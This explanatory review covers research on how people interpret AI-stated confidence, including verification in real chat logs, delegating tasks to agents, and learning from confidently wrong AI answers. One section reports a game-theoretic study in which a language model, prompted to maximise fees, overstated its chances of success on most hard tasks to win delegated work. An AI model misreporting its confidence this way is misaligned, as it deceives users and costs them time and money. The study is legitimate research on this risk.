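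People can feel sure about when to rely on an AI and still be wrong, so flat confidence isn't necessarily a bad result. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models were the most confident in their ability to decide, and some of them were probably too confident. In an exploratory analysis, the cards made people with more knowledge of AI more confident and people with less knowledge less confident. Participants didn't have to act on an answer and couldn't check one, so the experiment doesn't show whether lower trust would have led to better decisions.

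People may prefer being told what to do over being reminded that AI makes mistakes. Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" to statements such as "AI can make mistakes". Most already knew that AI could be wrong. Their preference doesn't show that they would follow the instruction.

### Checking in real conversations

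People in experiments know they are being studied, and they often have sources within easy reach. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead took 489,283 pairs of AI answers and users' next messages from two public collections of conversations and used a language model to classify the users' messages. Users questioned the answer in some way in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs where they were replying to something that could be checked. Biswas and Lin counted a message as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") and as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction.

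Users were slightly more likely to ask for support for an answer after the AI had expressed uncertainty. The ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 10% higher, so 10 requests for every 100 acceptances would become 11. The ratio of challenges to acceptances was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 8% higher after the AI expressed uncertainty, but the ratio of challenges to acceptances was 14% lower. This may be because people responded to a doubtful diagnosis by asking about it instead of arguing.

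These are correlations, and an AI may express more uncertainty about difficult or vague questions, whose answers users might have queried anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic, the length of the answer and the model, but could not adjust for everything that makes a question difficult. The features of an answer also predicted what the user did next barely better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.55. The opening topic, the user's purpose and the point in the conversation predicted this slightly better, at 0.59.

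Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This fits the finding that many people check everything or nothing, although some conversations may have contained more bad answers.

The larger problem is that conversation logs miss most verification, because they do not record clicks on sources or searches in another window. If a user looked up an answer, found that it was right and continued the conversation, the classifier would have counted her as accepting it without question. If she closed the chat to look elsewhere and never came back, Biswas and Lin left the exchange out because it had no next message. A hedge could therefore send many people to outside sources without these records showing it. Few answers also gave users a direct way to check them.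 About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

The only checking that conversation logs record is asking the AI again, which is not verification and may do little to prevent overreliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. They planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and measured how many ended up in participants' work. Participants who relied too heavily on it sometimes hesitated over a planted error and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. In a log, these questions could have looked like careful checking.

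## Handing over a whole task on the AI's word

Most of the users in the studies so far could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to rely on it. Someone who asks an agent (an AI system that acts on her behalf) to add a feature to a program or book a trip has to decide before the agent has done any work. If the agent says it can do the job, she has no result to inspect for weak points or check against a source. She can test the work afterwards, but by then she has already spent time or money on it, and some errors appear late. For example, a faulty feature may run for weeks until an unusual input breaks it.

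It is harder to learn from experience when to trust an agent than when to trust a chatbot. Someone who rejects a chatbot's answer can still look up whether it was right, but if she does a task herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded. She learns how good the agent is only by delegating. The company behind the agent may also earn money whenever she delegates, which gives it a reason to prefer an agent that sounds sure.

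### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues built a game to study this conflict of interest, and the delegation threshold used earlier is part of it. A user and an agent play two rounds, with one task in each. The numbers below come from their experiment, rescaled so that a finished task is worth 100.

At the start of a round, the agent privately learns its chance of completing the task, which is 85% if the task is easy for it and 15% if the task is hard. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20%. The agent then reports high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent reports whatever earns it the most in fees over the two rounds.

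After seeing the report, the user chooses whether to do the task herself or delegate it. If she does it herself, she always succeeds, but the effort is equivalent to losing 50. If she delegates, she pays a fee of 10, which the agent keeps even if it fails, so delegating is the better choice when the chance of success is above 60%. She considers only the current round, so she never delegates just to find out how good the agent is. She sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates, and otherwise can learn only from the report.

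After each round, she updates her beliefs about whether the agent is honest and whether it is able. Suppose she starts at 50% on both, and strategic agents always report high confidence. This table gives the figures from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The last column is the chance of success she should infer if the agent next reports high confidence.

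| After the first round | Agent is honest | Agent is able | Success if the next report is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| High report, task succeeds | 46% | 75% | 68% |
| High report, task fails | 13% | 36% | 45% |
| Low report, no delegation | 100% | 20% | 85% |

One event can move a user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability in opposite directions. A report of low confidence proves that the agent is honest, because only honest agents make one here, but it also suggests that the agent finds most tasks hard. A success makes the agent look much more able but slightly less honest, since strategic agents report high confidence more often than honest ones. A failure makes the agent look less able and, especially, less honest, and leaves the user unwilling to delegate again.

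### Why strategic agents don't report honestly

A user who believed that every agent reported the truth would take any report of high confidence as proof that the task was easy. If the agent failed, she would blame bad luck, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task would therefore gain by reporting high confidence, since it would collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing) in this game, except where the report doesn't affect the agent's pay.

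How much a strategic agent overstates depends on how far it values the present fee over the next one, and on how much trust it can afford to lose. Take the user in the table and an agent with a hard task. Let *w* be the weight that the agent puts on this round's fee, which leaves 1 − *w* for the next. If it reports high confidence, it gets this fee for certain but gets the next one only if the task happens to succeed, which has a 15% chance. If it reports low confidence, it loses this fee but keeps her trust and gets the next one. Overstating pays when

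$$w+0.15\,(1-w)>1-w,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad w>0.46$$

An agent above this threshold overstates on every hard task. A more patient agent doesn't, because it would lose too much if it failed. But it isn't always honest either, because if it were, she would forgive its failures, and it would then gain by overstating. So it overstates on some hard tasks and tells the truth on others.

Overstating its confidence is safer for the agent when the user is surer of its honesty. If she started out 90% confident that the agent was honest, then after one failure she would still infer a 62% chance of success from a report of high confidence, and would delegate again. The agent would then overstate on every hard task, however patient it was.

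Strategic agents can also gain by understating their confidence, but only in the unusual case where the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, so whatever the fee or the value of the task, she can read reports this way only if she thinks an agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. Strategic agents then report low confidence on easy tasks, which can get them the work, and high confidence on some of the hard ones. She tends to turn them down after those high reports, so she doesn't see them fail.

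### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b play the agent. OpenAI released this open language model in 2025, and it is well behind the best current ones. The prompt gave the model the rules, the user's current beliefs about it and its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from the model misjudging its own ability. They made 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee, and in each they collected 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard one.

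The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, even though it had information showing only a 15% chance of success on them. In 75 of the 100 situations, it overstated its chances on at least half of the hard tasks. It almost never understated its chances on easy tasks, where it reported high confidence 98% of the time.

The prompt contributed a lot to this overstating. It described the model as "STRATEGIC", explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and told it to maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows what one model did when instructed to pursue fees. It doesn't show that a commercial agent would do the same without such an instruction, although Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar incentive. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording. Across the five versions with a reported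 rate, the model overstated on between 56% and 86% of hard tasks, and the headline figure comes from the version with the lowest rate.

The model might have overstated more often if it had predicted the user's behavior better. It overstated on only 72% of hard tasks in the situations where the theory predicts overstating on all of them. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance that she would at 68% on average. Where a failure could not have lost it the next fee, it still expected to earn less than half of that fee. A more capable model might not make these mistakes.

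In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence in its own answers from 0 to 1, once with a plain prompt and once inside the game. In the game, average confidence rose from 82% to 86% while accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The more serious change was that confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It was 29 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones with the plain prompt, but only 14 points higher in the game. When the model stated confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time with the plain prompt and 74% of the time in the game. Because the model stated its confidence along with an answer, this is weaker evidence about forecasts that an agent makes before starting a task.

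### What overstating costs the user

Overstating confidence at this rate can cancel the benefit of delegating, as an example with the game's payoffs shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 tasks are easy for the agent and the rest are hard. Delegating an easy task leaves the user 25 better off than doing it herself (75 on average instead of 50), and delegating a hard one leaves her 45 worse off (5 instead of 50). With an honest agent, she delegates only the easy tasks and gains 1,250. If the agent also reports high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and she believes it, she delegates another 28 and loses 1,260 on them, slightly more than she gained on the easy ones.

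Knowing exactly how often the agent overstates wouldn't help the user. She would know that 28 of the 78 high reports were false, but not which ones, so she could do no better than ignore the agent and gain nothing. A user who discovers that an agent exaggerates can discount all of its high reports, but she still lacks the information about each task that a truthful report would have given her.

Arghal and colleagues made a similar calculation for populations that mix honest and strategic agents, using the reporting rates they had measured. They defined the gains from delegation as the difference between what a user earns with a fully honest agent and with no agent. A user who took reports at face value lost 68% of those gains on average. About 71% of that loss, or 48% of the possible gains, came from information that no user could recover. A user who knew how strategic agents report, and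 had accurate beliefs about how common honest and able agents were, could have recovered the other 20% of the gains.

The 68% figure depends heavily on assumptions. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that strategic agents always report high confidence in the second, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. For less able agents, they used the reports of a model described as able. When they tested this in 20 of the situations, with a different version of the prompt, a model described as less able overstated its confidence 11 percentage points less often. On the other hand, with the most damaging prompt, the user would have lost 85% of the gains.

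A larger share of able agents reduces the harm to a trusting user but doesn't remove it. If every agent were strategic, she would do worse than with no agent at all unless at least 64% of agents were able. Even if all were able, she would lose 36% of the gains. A sceptical user, who knew that strategic agents exaggerate but underestimated how many were able, turned down so much good work that she did worse than the trusting user once more than 73% of agents were able.

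All of these calculations model the user as someone who updates their beliefs without error. Nobody has shown that people would react to an agent's reports in this way. The game also leaves out things that real users can do, such as reading reviews, trying an agent on a small task first, or agreeing to pay only for work that succeeds.

### How people decide whether to delegate

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied real choices about whether to hand a task to an AI without seeing its work first. Their 240 American participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

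People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate, and less when they were confident in themselves. When both were analyzed together, each ten-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 100) went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and each ten-point increase in self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds. These effects are modest. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate about 55% of the time with ten more points of belief in the AI. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI matters more than self-confidence, but the two effects are close enough in size that the difference could be due to chance. Someone who simply relied on whichever she thought more likely to be right, herself or the AI, would give the two beliefs equal weight.

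The paper doesn't describe the AI stating its confidence, so participants' beliefs about its accuracy must have come from elsewhere, including their general attitudes to automation. Before they had seen the AI do a task, participants expected it to be about 8 percentage points more accurate for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation. Beliefs also carried over from the previous task: if participants' belief in the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, they started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may well be good at another, but carry-over would have misled people here, where the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. A reliable statement of confidence about the task at hand could correct such expectations if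 people paid attention to it.

In one respect, these participants had an easier job than the user in the Confidence Game. After every round they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even when they had answered the question themselves, so they could learn how good the AI was without delegating to it.

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) asked 73 students to complete 16 small jobs in a working website management system, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Fifty of the students had a chat assistant that could do the jobs for them, and the researchers told them so. They also told half of these 50 to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

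Despite these assurances, the students used the assistant sparingly and very unevenly. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how many messages they sent. The type of job made no detectable difference, and students sent slightly more messages for deletions than for updates, although a deletion is harder to undo. But the number of messages is a crude measure of delegation, because a user can hand over a whole job in one message, while a cautious user may send several. The researchers also gave every student the same assurances, so the study can't show how students would respond to an agent's own estimate that varied from job to job.

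In Pochampally (2026), *Assistant or Actor?*, the task mattered more. Twenty students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom when it was offering advice or when little was at stake, but wanted to approve actions they couldn't undo and other people would see. An email task produced the sharpest drop in trust and the strongest demand for approval, while a higher-stakes task whose result they could verify did not. The deletions in Dizon and colleagues' experiment happened inside an application built for the study, so participants may have seen little real risk in them.

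The students also regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. Pochampally calls this "delegation regret". The sample is small, but the finding suggests that even an accurate statement of confidence may not be enough to make users comfortable delegating. An agent's estimate that it has a 95% chance of sending a suitable email may be correct, but the user may still object because she had not agreed to let it send one.

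Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found a similar wish for control in a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. Each respondent considered nine hypothetical tasks, drawn from 45, and chose how much of each an AI should do if it could do the task completely. They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. For mental health and emotional support, they chose "none" 32% of the time. Respondents who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more on the five-step scale of how much it should do. On average, they trusted an AI agent working alone less than a human worker or a team of both.

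When Wheeler and colleagues asked how the AI should do the task, some respondents described an agent that would do most of the work and then wait for approval, for example by finding an appointment but not confirming it. But only 9% of the usable replies explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say, and 3% asked for sources, reasoning or proof that the agent had done the task as intended. People may want these things without thinking to mention them. The survey did not measure how respondents would interpret an agent's own confidence, and because it measured trust and preferences at the same time, it can't establish that trust caused people to want more automation.

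### Asking the agent first

The direct test would let people ask an agent whether it can do a task, vary how well its replies predict success, and measure how often people hand the task over. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment, but it did not cover research on robots that assess their own abilities, which may include relevant work.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* has one of the closest designs. The AI split a question into smaller tasks, answered each one and marked its answer with a coloured badge, green if it was confident and orange if it was not. Participants could leave green answers alone, but for orange ones they had to add something of their own before continuing. The AI's confidence therefore determined who worked on what, but the software made that decision for the participants, who could already see the AI's answers.

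In the single-question experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, even people who couldn't see the AI's answer relied on the AI more when it expressed more confidence. So people respond to confidence when they have little other information. They may respond less when they're handing over an hour's work, because a mistake has worse consequences and they may care about things other than success, such as whether the agent will act without permission. But they also have more to gain by delegating, which could make them more willing to believe a confident agent.

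Before users delegate a task, a developer could also show them how well the model has done on similar tasks, as Gu (2026) proposes in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*. The record would come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Gu groups the questions by type and calculates how often each model wins in each group. An agent could not inflate this record by overstating its confidence on the task at hand. But a model can win most of its comparisons on a type of task and still fail at it, if the other models are worse. People also vote for the answer they prefer, which may depend on its length as well as its accuracy.

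## Adjusting after the AI has been confidently wrong

A user who treats expressed confidence as evidence has to learn from experience how reliable it is. If an AI's high-confidence answers often turn out wrong, she should rely on them less. If its low-confidence answers also tend to be wrong, the low confidence was justified and deserves more weight. Ideally, she changes only how she interprets the confidence scores, because an AI that states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time is as accurate as one that states 70% and is right equally often.

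A user can learn this only if she finds out which of the AI's answers were right. She often doesn't find out when she uses a chatbot, and when she uses an agent, she finds out only about the tasks she delegates.

### Miscalibrated scores without feedback

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when people get no feedback. In their first experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed across three groups of 42. It was 60% for the first (underconfident), 70% for the second (well calibrated) and 80% for the third (overconfident). After ten photographs, participants chose which of these three descriptions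 fitted their AI, then judged 30 more.

Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one correctly judged whether its confidence scores were too high, too low or about right. Random guessing would have averaged 14 in each group. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right. They had little evidence for judging them, since they could only compare the AI's answers with their own guesses, and people working alone get about 65% of these photographs right.

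The table shows what they did on the last 30 photographs. It also includes results from a second experiment, in which the researchers told people about the miscalibration.

| | Switched to AI's answer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, not told | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Well calibrated, not told | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
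| Overconfident, not told | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| Underconfident, told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated, told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident, told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

(The underreliance rates are best used to compare groups. They seem to count right answers that participants had already given themselves, since people who rejected 73% of right advice could hardly have adopted 57% of all conflicting advice.)

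Overconfidence led people to accept more wrong answers, and underconfidence led them to accept fewer right ones. Both roughly halved the benefit of the AI. If the overconfident AI's scores were simply 10 points higher, we would expect people to have accepted more of its right answers too, but they didn't. The researchers set each answer's score in advance, within 15 points of the average, and the well-calibrated AI's scores may also have better separated right answers from wrong ones. If so, calibration accounts for only part of the difference.

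The level of the scores affected behaviour much more in the photograph experiment than in Rechkemmer and Yin's, where people were hardly more likely to follow a more confident classifier. People in the photograph experiment may have relied on the scores more because they had no other information about the AI's accuracy, whereas Rechkemmer and Yin told participants how accurate their classifier was.

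### Telling people that the scores are off

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people three kinds of help during the first ten photographs. A statement said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, participants learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. This time, 32 of 42 people recognised the underconfident AI and 31 of 42 the overconfident one. About a quarter still got it wrong, which is surprising because the statement had told them the answer.

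The help reduced overreliance on the overconfident AI by about 10 points, but underreliance rose by 7, and participants' accuracy did not detectably improve. With the underconfident AI, the help changed participants' reliance very little. Their small response is hard to defend, because the statement gave the example of an AI that states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and anyone who took that seriously would have accepted nearly every answer.

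People who knew that an AI's confidence scores were miscalibrated seem to have concluded that its answers were bad too, but they had not learned how to correct for the miscalibration. They rated their trust in the AI's predictions at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 for people with the well-calibrated AI, although all the AIs were equally accurate.

The statement probably caused most of the effect, because ten photographs provide very little evidence of a 10-point error. An AI with 80% accuracy would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other.

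### After a run of confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 questions with a simulated AI's answers and confidence scores. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then got feedback. The questions were about fictional things, so the score was the only useful clue. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, with scores of 45% to 85% on its right answers and 20% to 55% on its wrong ones. For some participants, the researchers inserted a run of wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%, starting at the eleventh question.

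The table shows results for different lengths of this run, from groups of 27 to 39 people.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgments right, up to question 40 | Judgments right, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
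| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no clearly detectable effect on bets. After five, people bet about 1.3 cents less than the control group, and their bets had not recovered by the end of the session, 45 normal questions later. They did relearn how to judge the AI from its scores. After question 40, they were right about it 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had seen no planted errors.

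Some of this caution was reasonable. Someone who saw five planted errors in the session would also have seen about 14 right answers with scores above 70%, so answers with scores that high were right only about three times in four. In the control group, they were always right. Still, people would have made the most money on average by betting the full 10 cents whenever their judgment was more likely right than wrong, so their lower bets cost them money. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, which was too short to show whether distrust would last until the next day.

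Showing low confidence in right answers also reduced people's later earnings, by about as much as confident errors did. Another 40 people saw five right answers with confidence scores of 10% to 40%. Their bets fell less than after confident errors, but they then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group.

Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, participants bet 0.9 cents less on that subject and 0.5 cents less on the other. Whether users should generalise like this depends on whether the AI's confidence scores are wrong for the same reason in both subjects, which users usually can't know.

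### Learning to correct a biased score

People can learn to correct for an AI's biased confidence scores when the feedback is good enough. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only clue to whether its claim would be marked right. Participants got feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was marked right half the time in every group, but depending on the group, its scores were reasonable, too high, too low or reversed (low scores went with answers marked right).

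Participants with the overconfident AI correctly judged 55% of its answers in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. People with the underconfident AI learned equally well. Participants found reversed scores much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in the other groups.

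Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. Let *c* be the AI's stated confidence and *v* the user's belief that the answer is right. Then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where *b* is her general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly she responds to its scores. After each answer, she compares her belief with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities at some learning rate *α*:

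$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha\,(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The full model allows different learning rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers. At the start, the average participant had a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, so she gave an answer stated at 90% confidence an 89% chance of being right, and one stated at 50% a 65% chance. If her learning rate is 0.1 and an answer stated at 90% turns out wrong, her belief in the next such answer falls to 83%, while her belief in an answer stated at 50% falls only to 63%. If the wrong answer had been stated at 50%, her belief in answers stated at 90% would barely have changed. A user who learns this way loses more trust after a confident error than after a hesitant one, and she loses it mostly in confident answers, as she should.

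The scores in this experiment were far more informative than those of real AI systems. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.99. The hedges that Zhou and colleagues' trivia players quickly learned to use were also far more informative than those of real systems.

Where outcomes are less clear-cut, people often report no change in belief. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their delegation experiment, in which participants stated after every round how accurate they thought the AI was. The stated belief stayed exactly the same 67% of the time. On average, beliefs moved about half as far as a Bayesian calculation would suggest, but when they did change, the change was about as large as the calculation suggests. Biswas and colleagues note that participants may have changed their minds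 slightly without moving the slider. Bigger surprises made a change more likely, which would help people notice confident errors.

### Overconfident advisers and witnesses

People also penalise other people for being confidently wrong, at least when the error is obvious. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this, which Jarrett (2007) summarises in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a trial transcript in which a witness was either certain or unsure. They found the certain witness more credible until the transcript revealed an error about when the thief had left the room, and then they found the unsure witness more credible. In the other, 103 people compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. They preferred the confident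 witness until they learned that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they preferred the unconfident one. That mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so people were generalising from one subject to another, much like the participants who bet less on trivia after the AI's errors in mathematics.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, examined what happens when errors are harder to discover. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The adviser was about 95% or 30% confident and either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. The researchers measured how credible participants found the adviser and how far they moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

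In the first study, 184 people received free feedback after each of these five photographs. They rated the confident adviser who was always wrong least credible, at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the unsure adviser who was always wrong. But the researchers found no sign that misplaced confidence reduced the adviser's influence. People moved much further toward the advice of accurate advisers (0.84) than inaccurate ones (0.54), while confidence had no detectable effect on how far they moved.

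The second study had 377 participants and varied the feedback they could get. Participants who got no feedback moved their estimates much further towards confident advice (0.93) than towards unsure advice (0.60), whether or not the advice was right. Another group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, and a perfect estimate earned two tickets. This group also moved further towards confident advice (0.77 compared with 0.54), but among those who bought feedback at least once, the advice's confidence made no difference to how far they moved.

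Not buying feedback was often sensible at that price. It is more worrying that people bought it an average of 0.63 times out of five when the adviser was confident, and 1.58 times when the adviser was unsure. Confidence therefore discourages the checks that would expose an overconfident adviser. An AI that sounds sure when it is wrong could go undetected in the same way whenever checking takes effort.

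Showing people how an adviser's forecasts turned out doesn't always stop them from preferring an overconfident adviser. In an experiment by Price and Stone that Sah and colleagues discuss, people saw 24 stock forecasts from each of two advisers, along with the outcomes. Both advisers predicted the same direction every time and were right 18 times, but one stated probabilities 15 points more extreme than the other. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two thirds of the students in Stone's research would rather hire the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the difference between the advisers may have been too small for people to notice.

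### How many answers it takes

That suggestion is plausible, because differences of this size take a surprisingly long time to detect. Suppose a user wants to know whether an AI's confident answers are right 90% of the time or only 75%. She counts the errors in *n* confident answers and decides that the AI is the better one if there are no more than *k*. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer is

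$$P(X\le k)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}e^{i}(1-e)^{n-i}$$

with *e* equal to 0.10 for the better AI and 0.25 for the worse one. The table shows how often she would make each kind of mistake.

| Confident answers seen | Errors allowed | Takes the 90% AI for the 75% one | Takes the 75% AI for the 90% one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 24% |
| 24 | 3 | 21% | 12% |
| 40 | 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 11 | 4% | 4% |

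She needs to find out whether 40 confident answers were right to keep both risks at 10% or less, and 70 to keep both at 5% or less. A real user would need more, because these figures apply to someone who remembers every outcome and knows that only two accuracy rates are possible. If the AI is confident in half its answers and she learns the outcome of one in five of those, she will have to read 400 answers to learn 40 outcomes.

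Few experiments come close to giving people enough examples to learn the difference between 90% and 75%. Participants saw eight medical answers in Kim and colleagues' study and ten puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues' participants made 40 guesses, but only eight were in the highest confidence band. In Li, Yang and colleagues' second experiment, people received feedback on ten photographs, across all levels of confidence. None of these studies can show that people are unable to learn the difference, because even a perfect learner would often have got it wrong with so few examples.

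Large failures are much easier to detect. An adviser who is right 95% of the time would be wrong five times in a row only about three times in ten million, so five photographs were more than enough to reveal the worst adviser's overconfidence in Sah and colleagues' experiment. People also learned quickly in the dots experiment, where the overconfident AI was almost always wrong when it stated 60% confidence. People therefore seem able to discount sources that are badly and visibly overconfident. But overconfidence of 10 or 15 percentage points could go unnoticed for months, and a user who did suspect it might well be reacting to a few unlucky answers.

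### Weeks of real use

In theory, people who use an AI every day for months could see enough answers to learn how often it is right when it sounds confident. A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tracked how people responded to an AI's stated confidence over weeks of ordinary use. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure reliance immediately after people use a system. It describes some exceptions, including a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time despite recognising its imperfections.

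*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people's use of AI for problem-solving in three waves, suggests that participants' trust may have grown beyond their ability to verify the results on complex technical tasks. Growing trust could be good learning, if the AI was accurate enough to deserve it, or it could be habit. The paper leans towards habit, but growing reliance could also reflect better AI systems, and a survey of general attitudes can't show whether people had learned which confident answers to doubt.

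Ordinary use also gives less clear feedback than an experiment. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid at work, distinguishes uncertainty in the situation from uncertainty introduced by the AI. A driver who follows a confident recommendation and earns little may have received bad advice or just had a slow night. Unless she can tell which, she may learn little about how reliable the AI's confidence is, even over hundreds of shifts.

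## Whether people treat stated confidence as evidence or as reassurance

When an AI's confidence scores are good, a user who treats them as evidence and one who treats them as reassurance may both follow the AI more often at 95% confidence than at 60%. Four tests can tell these two users apart.

| Test | User who treats confidence as evidence | User who treats it as reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Relies more on confident answers only as far as they are more often right | Relies more on whatever sounds surer |
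| Doubt | Responds to doubt as well as to confidence | Accepts doubtful answers anyway |
| Checking | Moves her checks to doubtful answers | Checks less overall |
| Self-confidence | Feels surer of her own judgment only if it has become more accurate | Feels surer either way |

### How sure the AI sounds and how often it is right

How far a statement of confidence *s* should change a user's mind depends on how much more often the AI makes it when it is right than when it is wrong. In terms of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), Bayes' rule gives

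$$\text{odds after }s=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{right})}{P(s\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The agent in the first worked example stated confidence before 90% of its successes and 60% of its failures, so its stated confidence multiplies the odds of success by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If an AI states confidence equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, the ratio is 1 and its stated confidence should not change anyone's estimate of the odds.

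In several experiments, the researchers set this ratio to 1 or close to it, and people still responded to the statements. They agreed less with answers to which Kim and colleagues had randomly added hedges, and in the fact-checking experiment they used more of the high-certainty verdicts, although those were no more accurate. Strictly speaking, these participants failed the informativeness test. But they had little or no feedback to show them that the statements were uninformative. People who hedge usually have a reason, so someone who meets an AI for the first time is right to give its hedges some weight.

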